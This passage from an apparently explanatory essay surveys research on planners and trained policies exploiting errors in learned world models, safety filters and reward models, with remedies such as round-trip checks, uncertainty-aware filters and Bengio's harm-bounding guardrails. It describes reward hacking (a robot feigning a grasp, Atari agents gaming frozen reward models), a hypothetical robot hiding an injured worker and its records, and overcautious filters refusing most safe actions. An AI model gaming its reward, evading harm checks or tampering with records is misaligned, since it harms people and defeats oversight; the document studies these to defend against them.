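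The actions themselves are slightly more informative. Some failing Wall plans contained moves larger than any in the training data, and the share of such moves scored 0.63 on that task. Clipping every move to the range in the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised success to 52%. On the cube task, clipping left the rate at 16%, because only 3% of the actions were out of range. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. Clipping also slightly lowered success on the cube task and on TwoRoom, another navigation task, presumably because some good plans need large moves.

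### The mislabeled positions

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the released training data. Each record contains an image of the dot and a stored position. For each unit of action, the dot moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted half the true change in position for each action. A plan whose predicted position reaches the goal therefore needs moves that are too large for the real dot.

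Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its success rate from 39% to 82%. Extra training alone did not explain the gain. On a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 84% success with corrected labels but only 42% with the original ones.

This supports LeCun's view that safety will come from ordinary engineering, since most of the trouble went away once someone found the fault and fixed it. The Wall figures therefore reflect one bad dataset more than world models in general. But the fault had been easy to miss, because the model's error on held-out data looked normal, as expected if those data contained the same mistake. The planner found the fault without anyone looking for it.

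A lower average error doesn't guarantee fewer adversarial plans either. On TwoRoom, recalibrating the released model cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

### Reading the actions back

A plan is easier to check than an adversarial image because it comes with a list of actions to compare with the prediction. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the action between two successive latent states. If a plan calls for a push of ten units but the model's predicted states look like the result of a push of five, something is wrong with the prediction, even if the final scene looks perfect. The researchers call this comparison the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

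These world models predict one state for every five actions, which complicates the comparison. A step left followed by a step right ends in the same place as a step right followed by a step left, so the two states cannot reveal the individual actions. They can reveal the sum. On TwoRoom, a network trained to read back the sum explained 96% of its variation, while one trained to read back each action did no better than guessing the average. The check therefore compares sums:

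r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

H is the number of five-action blocks in the plan, g is the small network, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in block t. The planner adds a weighted r to each candidate's predicted cost. The check only has to give bad plans a higher total cost than good ones often enough to change the ranking, so it does not have to identify bad plans reliably.

On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 76% without correcting any labels. The table compares it with the other remedies Tian and colleagues tried there.

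| Remedy on Wall | Problems solved by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 30 rounds | 39% | 52% |
| Clipping the actions | 52% | 37% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% | not given |
| Penalizing disagreement among five predictors | 61% | not given |
| Reading back individual actions | 64% | not given |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Correcting the training labels | 82% | 5% |

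The five predictors form an ensemble, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Separately trained networks are expected to disagree where they have little data. This works less well when they have all learned from the same wrong labels, because they can then agree on the wrong answer. That may be why the ensemble performed worse than the check.

The check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, though only slightly on the two-jointed arm, from 37% to 41%. On a third model, JEPA-WM, it raised MPPI's success on Wall from 56% to 94%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time. In the six combinations with low rates, it did not significantly raise success, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%, so Tian and colleagues recommend against adding the check to those planners.

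The check is itself a trained network, and the planner now searches for plans that satisfy it too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 rounds, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%. They did not establish why, but the longer search may have begun to find plans that fool both networks. If so, the check only delays the problem on Wall. On the cube task, the longer search did not lower success.

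### What replanning hides

Most published tests of world models let the agent replan from a new image after carrying out some or all of a plan. On the Wall task, Zhou and colleagues reported 74% success for a single plan and 96% with replanning. Their single-plan figure is higher than any that Tian and colleagues measured for CEM alone, probably because the test problems and settings differed.

The released procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to deteriorate. Under that procedure, Tian and colleagues found that CEM solved 54% of problems with its first plan and 88% by its second. The round-trip check raised the first figure to 66% but the second only to 89%. Someone who saw only the final scores would have thought the planner worked well. On the cube task, where the released search runs longer, the check still raised success with replanning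 from 70% to 81%.

Replanning can correct the error when a dot ends up in the wrong room. It helps the warehouse robot less, because a new image taken after the crate has hit the worker comes too late. For a harm penalty, the first plan's success therefore matters more than the episode's.

The short search also offers real protection, which supports the earlier suggestion that limiting search may help. But stopping at the best single round still solved only 56% of the Wall problems, although 82% were solved in at least one round. The best time to stop varies by problem, and the predicted cost doesn't indicate when that is.

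### Retraining the world model

Another approach is to repair the model so that there are fewer errors to find. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tried two ways to do this on DINO-WM. Their planner adjusts the actions by gradient descent, as LeCun's actor would. This is much faster than CEM but had performed far worse. In the original tests by Zhou and colleagues, planning once by gradient descent solved 28% of the block-pushing problems, compared with 86% for CEM.

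Parthasarathy and colleagues first retrained the model on the states its planner reaches. The planner produces a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the researchers add the true outcome to the training data. This is close to LeCun's picture of investigating failures and fixing them one by one. It made surprisingly little difference. In the revised version of the paper, success with replanning stayed at 76% on block pushing and 80% on Wall, and rose only in the maze, from 68% to 88%. Retraining also didn't narrow the gap between what the model predicted and what the simulator did. They conclude that a lack of data on those states is not necessarily the cause of the problem.

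Their other method is adversarial training. For each example in the data, they look for a small change to the latent state and the action that makes the model's prediction as bad as possible, then train the model to predict the true next state anyway:

min over θ of the average of max over δ of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

Here θ is the model's weights, z′ is the true next state, and fixed limits keep both changes δ small. The training doesn't require a simulator, and it takes about twice as much compute as usual because one gradient step is enough to find a useful change.

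This raised success from 76% to 92% on block pushing, from 80% to 96% on Wall, and from 42% to 76% on the two-jointed arm. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but success rose on all three tasks, and gradient planning now matched or beat CEM on the original model in each of them. The training also smoothed the predicted cost, which may explain the gains. In plots from before the training, small changes to a plan made the cost jump up and down, creating many false low points where a gradient search could get stuck.

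The protection may not carry over to a different planner. In the first version of the paper, CEM's success on Wall without replanning fell from 74% to 30% after adversarial training, although with replanning it rose from 82% to 94%. Engineers who harden a model against one planner would have to retest it before switching to another.

This kind of adversarial training also leaves the encoder unchanged. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) tested DINO-WM with the hardened predictor by slightly altering the camera image so that the encoder would produce the latent state of a quite different scene. On Wall, the position they read from the latent state was almost exactly right for clean images and badly wrong for altered ones.

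They also prove that no predictor can make up for this. If images of two different situations produce the same latent state, the predictor receives the same input for both and must predict the same result for a given action. If the action's results differ between the two situations, at least one prediction is wrong. In practice, training predictors on attacked images helped little or not at all, and it made the predictors worse on clean images.

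Retraining the encoder to give the same output for clean and altered images restored planning almost completely. It also helped another model, r2Dreamer, which scores plans with an internal reward function. In a reaching task, altered images made r2Dreamer score the wrong plan higher in 90% of cases, and retraining the encoder cut this to 15%.

These attacks require an outsider who knows the weights and can edit the camera image, which is more than a planner can do. But they show a drawback of freezing an encoder. DINO-WM keeps its encoder fixed so that the predictor can rely on stable latent states, but this also preserves any weaknesses the encoder had when it was frozen.

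### Blocking the gradient that finds the errors

Engineers can also restrict the search instead of changing the model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) presents GRASP, a planner that does this as part of its method. Ordinary gradient planning computes gradients back through a long chain of predictions, and they become unreliable as the chain grows. GRASP instead starts with a guess for every intermediate state, then adjusts the guesses and the actions together until each state follows from the one before.

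This lets the optimizer alter states directly, which creates a new problem because the altered states can be adversarial examples for the world model. Psenka and colleagues found that they could take a state far from the goal, change it very slightly, and have the model predict arrival at the goal in a single step with no action.

Their solution is to treat each state as a constant when calculating how to improve the step that follows it. GRASP minimizes

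Σ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + γ Σ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − g‖²

where F is the world model, g is the goal state, and γ sets how much weight the goal gets. The bar over s marks the blocked gradient. The optimizer can still lower the cost by changing an action, but it gets no information about how a slight change to the input state would sway the model. For block pushing over 40 steps, GRASP solved 59.0% of problems with the gradient blocked and 46.6% without. CEM was slightly better at that length, with 61.4%, but over 60 steps it managed only 7.2% against GRASP's 26.2%.

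Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable cost ignores these gradients entirely, some of its best solutions will be physically inconsistent plans. GRASP therefore periodically runs ordinary gradient descent through the whole chain. Without those steps, its success rate fell to 1.6%.

A more serious limitation is that the paper counts a plan as successful if the learned world model predicts that it reaches the goal. By that measure, the Wall plans that left the dot in the wrong room would also have counted as successes. The figures show that GRASP is a better optimizer over long plans, but they don't show how many of its plans would work in the simulator.

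### Driving on a frozen model

LeCun's group encountered this problem before his 2022 position paper. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained a world model on 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from a California highway. They then froze it and used its gradients to train a driving policy to keep its predicted cost low. The cost rose when the car came close to other vehicles or drifted over lane markings.

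The policy optimized against the frozen model had a very low predicted cost, 0.05, but never reached the end of the road without crashing or driving off it. It covered 14.9 meters on average. It did worse than a car that held its speed and direction, which succeeded 16.2% of the time.

Henaff and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a second cost term for the model's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times with different parts of the network switched off at random and checking how much the predictions varied. The penalty kept the policy to situations where the model's predictions were stable. The predicted cost more than doubled, to 0.13, but the car now reached the end of the road 73.5% of the time. Some of the remaining crashes may be an artifact of the test, in which the other cars replayed their recorded paths and did not try to avoid the controlled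 one.

An agent that keeps learning from the real world can correct its model's optimistic errors when it acts on them and sees the results, much as LeCun's critic would. Freezing matters because a model learned from a fixed set of recordings never gets this correction.

This is the only one of these studies with a cost that resembles a penalty for harm. A fixed formula computes closeness to other cars on a map-like image, and a network was also trained to predict that cost from the world model's output. In the other planning tests, the cost is a distance to a goal or a reward for a simple simulated task, and the worst outcome is a misplaced dot, block or arm. Most of the plans are only a few dozen actions long. The studies give good evidence that a search can exploit errors in *predicted states*. They don't measure how often it would exploit errors in a harm detector that reads those states,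 because none of the planners had to get past a classifier trained to recognize injury or failure.

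## Robots that rely on a learned failure classifier

Robotics researchers have built controllers that check every action using a learned failure classifier. A latent safety filter sits between the robot's motors and its task policy, which controls the robot's ordinary work. The filter's one fixed rule is to keep the robot out of a failure set, the states that engineers want it to avoid. A classifier trained on labeled recordings of failures, such as spilled bags or toppling towers, determines which latent states belong to that set. This makes the filter the closest working counterpart of a hardwired harm cost, although the harm in these experiments is usually minor, such as a fallen block.

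*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tries to fix the main weakness of an earlier filter of this kind, which it calls LatentSafe.

### The safety value

The classifier gives each latent state *z* a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. A filter that checked only this margin would often act too late. A car heading for a wall at full speed has not failed yet, even when no steering can save it. The filter therefore uses a safety value V(z), the lowest margin the robot will meet from *z* onward if it does everything it can to stay safe:

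V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action *a*. Suppose the margin is 0.8 now, braking leads to a future whose lowest margin is 0.3, and driving on leads to one whose lowest margin is −0.5. Braking gives the maximum, so V is 0.3. A negative V means the robot will fail whatever it does. The formula has no term for the task, so a quick delivery can't make up for a failure, though it could in LeCun's weighted sum.

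Seo and colleagues estimate V by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model predicts, with a slight discount for later events. The same training produces a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest V. At run time, the filter predicts the next state that the task policy's proposed action would lead to and computes its V. The robot carries out the proposed action if V is above a small threshold δ, and the fallback action otherwise.

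Of the two policies, only the fallback policy is trained to maximize V, for up to 200,000 rounds and entirely inside the world model. The task policy, which might be a person with a remote control or a network trained on the task, has no access to V, so it doesn't search for actions that the filter wrongly allows. If the world model predicts an escape route that doesn't exist, the fallback policy's training tends to find it. V is then too high as well, because a state counts as safe if any sequence of actions leads out of danger. One false escape route can make the filter allow a dangerous action and leave the robot with a useless fallback.

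### A car that jumps to safety

Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must stay out of a circle and a rectangle. None of the training recordings shows a car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts a drive into it, the predicted car enters the rectangle and then jumps to a safe spot elsewhere. The classifier correctly scores that spot as safe, so V is high and the filter lets the simulated car drive into the rectangle. Planners exploited the same kind of prediction error on the Wall task.

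The remedy is to count high uncertainty as a failure in its own right, in a filter called UNISafe. An ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car) learns to predict the next latent state from the current state and action, and their disagreement serves as the warning sign. The uncertainty *u* is the entropy, or spread, of their pooled prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all five predict the same wide range of outcomes, *u* is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random. The new margin is

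ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. Once *u* exceeds ε, the margin is negative, however safe the predicted state looks. Since V looks ahead, training also teaches the fallback policy to steer away from places where the model may be unreliable.

The ensemble evaluates a state together with an action, not the predicted next state. In a version of the car test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe identified 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter that evaluated only how unusual the predicted state was. Tian and colleagues' novelty scores did badly on Wall for the same reason.

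### Setting the threshold

To choose ε, Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from held-out data. For the simulated block task, they set aside 100 recordings. In each one, they find the level of uncertainty that only 5% of the steps exceed, and they set ε so that about 95 of the 100 levels fall below it. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps will set off a false alarm.

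This guarantee covers only familiar situations. It doesn't limit the number of dangers the filter misses, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar recordings to count. In the car test, where the researchers knew the truth, they could check both kinds of error:

| Threshold ε | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| As calibrated | 93% | 95% |
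| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

The calibrated value turned out to be good, but a slightly higher one would have let through more than half of the unsafe states. Engineers with only familiar data would not have seen this.

### Blocks and Jenga

In the simulated block task, a robot arm has to pull out the middle block of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. Over 1,000 random starts, the results were:

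| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, random noise also counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures, though one run in five still failed. Leaving the noise in prevented a few more failures, but the robot often didn't finish (last row), which is why the researchers subtract the noise.

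Another task policy had learned by imitating 200 safe recordings. It failed 44% of the time without a filter and 51% of the time with LatentSafe. Since the task policy was the same in both cases, the extra failures presumably came from the overrides. Seo and colleagues observed that LatentSafe overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions and therefore proposes unsafe ones, as one would expect from a fallback policy trained to maximize a faulty score. UNISafe cut the failure rate to 15%, though 28% of runs timed out.

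The researchers also tried subtracting the uncertainty from the task policy's reward instead of using a filter. That policy failed 63% of the time, and 95% of the time when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%. The policy was weak to begin with, so this is modest evidence that a hard limit works better than a penalty.

Treating uncertainty as danger helps most when examples of failure are scarce. With 1,000 recordings of the car, all of them safe, LatentSafe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 50%, no better than chance, while UNISafe's was 84%. After the researchers added 500 recordings of random driving, many of which ran into the obstacle, both reached 97%. Recordings of real injuries are so scarce that a harm detector would probably have to learn from data like the first set, with few or no failures.

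The researchers then tested a real robot arm on a Jenga tower, with a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. They replayed 50 recorded motions that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe. The difference is impressive, but a replayed motion is about the easiest test for a filter because the motion can't change when the filter overrides it. The blocks also started in the same arrangement each time.

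UNISafe can also stop the robot and call for a person when even the fallback action's uncertainty exceeds ε. In the Jenga setup, changing the target block's color did not trigger a stop, but larger visual changes did. Such a rule might have helped in the Cruise taxi case, after the software misread the collision. Stopping is less suitable when it could leave someone in danger, such as when a robot is holding a crate over a person's head.

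### When the predictors agree and are wrong

Networks that agree can still make the same mistake, as the ensemble on Wall may have done. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to the car test, where the car travels 1.5 times as fast as it did in the training data. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

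Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly. After each step, it compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new image. From the recent errors it sets a radius *q*, which grows when errors exceed it and shrinks when they don't. The filter then looks for the least safe state within that distance of the next prediction ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

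The cap q_max comes from calibration recordings and keeps the search near realistic states. In the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback policy took over in time to steer around the obstacle.

This filter also searches for inputs that give extreme outputs from a trained network, but it looks for the *lowest* safety value. If the search finds an adversarial example, the robot will be too cautious, which is a much better way to fail. The fallback policy still comes from a search for high values, and the new radius doesn't correct it.

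Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. They replayed successful and failed throws under three conditions, for 480 runs in all. When the camera images reached the world model ten steps late, their own filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the next best. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe, one of the other filters, also did well because it flagged the motion as unfamiliar. In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter under altered conditions, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

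A filter that relies on measured errors can respond only after the model has made one. That works for a car that slides for several steps before reaching an obstacle, but it would not help a worker if the first large error was the crate hitting him. The theorem that Cao and Bansal prove is loose. At their hardware settings, it allows the error to exceed the radius in a fraction of steps as large as 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps, and this bound holds with only 75% probability. The theorem limits how often the radius is too small, and they state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

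### What caution costs

The robots that stalled had filters that rejected too many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how many safe actions such filters reject. In its test, a planner steers a ball through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. The filter checks each action, which consists of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. An action counts as dangerous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

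Mootz and colleagues calibrate on dangerous actions instead of familiar ones, and set the threshold so that a new dangerous action has at most, say, a 2% chance of being missed. A harm detector would need this guarantee. It requires a set of recorded dangerous actions, which they had because 16.8% of the random actions in their data were dangerous.

The table shows what the filters' refusal rates would mean for 1,000 random actions, 168 of them dangerous and 832 safe, if each filter missed dangerous actions at exactly the allowed rate.

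| Allowed miss rate | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions refused, filter reads the planner's latent state | Safe actions refused, filter has its own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 34 | 37 |
| 10% | 17 | 87 | 60 |
| 2% | 3 | 251 | 134 |
| 0.2% | 0.3 | 556 | 233 |

As the miss rate falls, the number of safe actions refused for each extra danger caught rises steeply. For the filter that reads the planner's latent state, lowering the miss rate from 20% to 10% means refusing about three more safe actions for each extra danger caught. Lowering it from 2% to 0.2% means refusing about a hundred. Preventing an injury is worth a hundred brief stops, but a robot that refuses two-thirds of its safe actions won't get much done, and its owners may be tempted to switch the filter off. By the earlier calculation, withstanding a search over 10,000 candidates requires a miss rate of 0.01%. Even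 a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 60% of safe actions at a miss rate of 0.2%, so engineers could not reach 0.01% by moving the threshold alone.

A better encoder helps more. The planner's encoder came from a type of world model that LeCun co-developed, and it was trained to keep the information needed to predict the next latent state. The encoder discarded the block, though it is plainly visible in the camera images. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It still met its 2% target because walls caused most of the dangers, but it missed 15% of those that the block caused. A guarantee that holds on average can therefore hide a serious weakness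 against one type of danger.

To measure this loss, they group similar states and actions into cells and count the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. They call this share the overlap. They prove that a filter making one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions to catch every danger in the data. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's encoder and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. A classifier that can distinguish actions within a cell does better than these figures, but it can't recover information that the encoder has discarded.

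Adding safety labels to the world model's own training hardly helped. With the separate encoder, the filter distinguished 86% of the pairs and missed only 3% of the dangers from the block. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same as with no filter, while collisions fell from 48% to 7% of runs. When the filter used the planner's latent state instead, the planner collided in 4% of runs but reached only 39% of the goals. This suggests changing LeCun's design, in which the cost module uses the same latent states as the planner. A harm detector with its own encoder would not depend on what information the planner's encoder keeps.

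The 2% bound applies to random actions like those in the data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to planned actions for future work. Their planner searched 300 candidate plans at a time but scored them without using the filter, so the search did not favor plans whose failures the filter misses. It would favor them if engineers included the filter's output in the planner's scoring, or had the planner keep proposing actions until one passed.

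Milder interventions can also reduce how much caution interferes with a robot's task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) adjust risky actions smoothly instead of switching to a fallback. They report twice the success rate of earlier switching filters.

### Cautious but plausible hypotheses

Cao and Bansal's filter evaluates the worst state close to the prediction. *StressDream*, from *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, similarly steers whole predicted videos toward bad but plausible outcomes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had already worked out a general form of this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They study how to bound the probability that an action causes harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right.

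In their framework, each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. A theory starts with a prior weight and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the data, which gives its posterior probability. Suppose a robot must drive over a tarpaulin in the aisle and has three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that driving on causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The tarpaulin covers nothing | 70% | 0.1% |
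| It covers loose boxes | 20% | 0.5% |
| It covers a person | 10% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 9%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would let the robot go ahead. A cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible, which is 90%, and blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove two main results. Both assume that the true theory is in a countable list of theories and has a prior weight above zero. The first also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It shows that, after enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability given by the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The proof relies on the true theory eventually dominating the others, but doesn't establish how much data is enough.

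The second result does not assume independence, which an agent violates whenever its actions change what it observes. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, the third theory's share is 10%, so the guardrail keeps it if α is 5% and drops it if α is 15%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. The highest harm probability among the kept theories is then never below the true one, for any action at any time.

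This bound is much stronger than the conformal guarantees because it covers all actions at once. A planner could search through millions of actions without finding one whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The conformal guarantees apply to an action drawn from the same source as the calibration data, and a planner's search can lead to actions far from that source.

This guarantee also makes the agent more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The 1,024 possible theories started with equal weight. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α would have to be below 0.00005. A realistic theory of the world would presumably start with far less weight than one in 1,024, which would require an even lower α. The guardrail refused almost every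 action when α was near zero, and the agent often blew itself up when α was near one. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

A valid bound on the risk of each action doesn't make a long run of actions safe. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

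The framework also suggests a way to stop the robot that hides an injured worker under a tarpaulin. One theory might define harm as people being injured, and another as the robot's records showing an injury. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the two theories, so a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail will block the first attempt. This works only if someone has included such a theory, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to produce the data about harm.

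In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that tests of AI systems are useful and should be required by law, but are not sufficient. Mathematical bounds on the probability of harm could in principle give some assurance about untried actions, which tests can't. But nobody can compute the necessary posteriors for a realistic set of theories, so he and his colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them. The guardrail would then depend on a learned detector again. They acknowledge this in their list of open problems, where they ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

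Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions without having goals of its own. LawZero plans to use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions may cause harm and blocks those that might. In 2026 LawZero argued in a formal safety case that training would not give the predictor a hidden agenda. If that is right, the guardrail would not deliberately let harmful actions through, but even an honest predictor can make mistakes, and another AI system could search for them.

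## Agents and language models trained against a frozen reward model

In most of the robot experiments, the policy that performed the task had not trained against the failure classifier. Language models, by contrast, routinely train against learned judges of their behavior, as game-playing agents did before them. The judge is often a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score behavior. The policy tries many behaviors, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is also a search, but it changes the policy's weights instead of producing a single plan, so a policy that finds an error in the reward model will keep exploiting it.

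### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A reward model learned to predict the answers, on the assumption that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. Meanwhile the agent trained to raise its predicted reward, and people kept comparing clips of its latest behavior. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, this taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

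The method worked much worse when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only part of the real objective from the early clips.

People can also give the wrong answers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of an object, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluators from the camera's angle. The reward model may have predicted their approval perfectly, so training it on more of the same judgments would not have helped. The researchers instead drew thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

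Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested the effect of freezing in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They first trained agents on nine games while continually updating the reward models with comparisons between clips. Most of these comparisons came from a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

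In no game did a new agent trained against a finished, frozen reward model do significantly better than agents whose reward model kept learning, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In those three games the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual score collapsed. This is overoptimization, in which further search raises the proxy score while the true score falls.

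Timing is part of the explanation. The reward models were trained on 25-step clips, and they matched the real score better over long stretches of play than over short ones. Ibarz and colleagues note that this makes a model exploitable in games where an agent can gain from imprecisely timed rewards. For example, an agent might collect predicted reward for approaching a treasure, then back away and approach again.

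With continual updates, such behavior soon appeared in the clips and received low marks, and the reward model stopped rewarding it. The researchers found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. The three reward models that failed had each come from a successful run, so having worked for one agent did not make them safe for the next. Freezing caused no such collapse in the other six games.

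### How the true score rises and falls

These experiments show that overoptimization happens, but not how much search it takes. Measuring that would take a huge number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. A policy then learned to score well on one of the smaller models, while the gold model's score was treated as the true score.

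The simplest way to optimize was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves the policy from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy gives answer *y*, and π(y) is the probability after optimization. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the average true score followed

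R(d) = d(α − βd)

where the original policy's average score counts as zero. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The researchers chose this formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

The table shows an illustrative case with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and about 147 candidates.

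| Candidates | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The proxy score would rise in every row. If the formula held that far, the true score would fall back to zero at about 24 million candidates.

This decline is much gentler than the one in the warehouse arithmetic, where a planner with 10,000 candidates almost always picked a harmful plan. One reason is that the formula describes an average over many questions, so one bad answer has little effect. But a harm penalty exists for cases where a single mistake can outweigh all the gains.

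Individual answers were also far more erratic than the average. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture the gap between the labels and what people want.

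β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with different constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid overoptimization.

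When the policy had five times as many parameters, its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same. This goes against the worry that a more capable agent will find more errors. But the test covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Policies that can do so might not follow these curves.

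### How much data a search needs

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They proved that, if true scores follow a normal distribution, the average gain over the original policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise this limit, however cleverly someone uses the comparisons.

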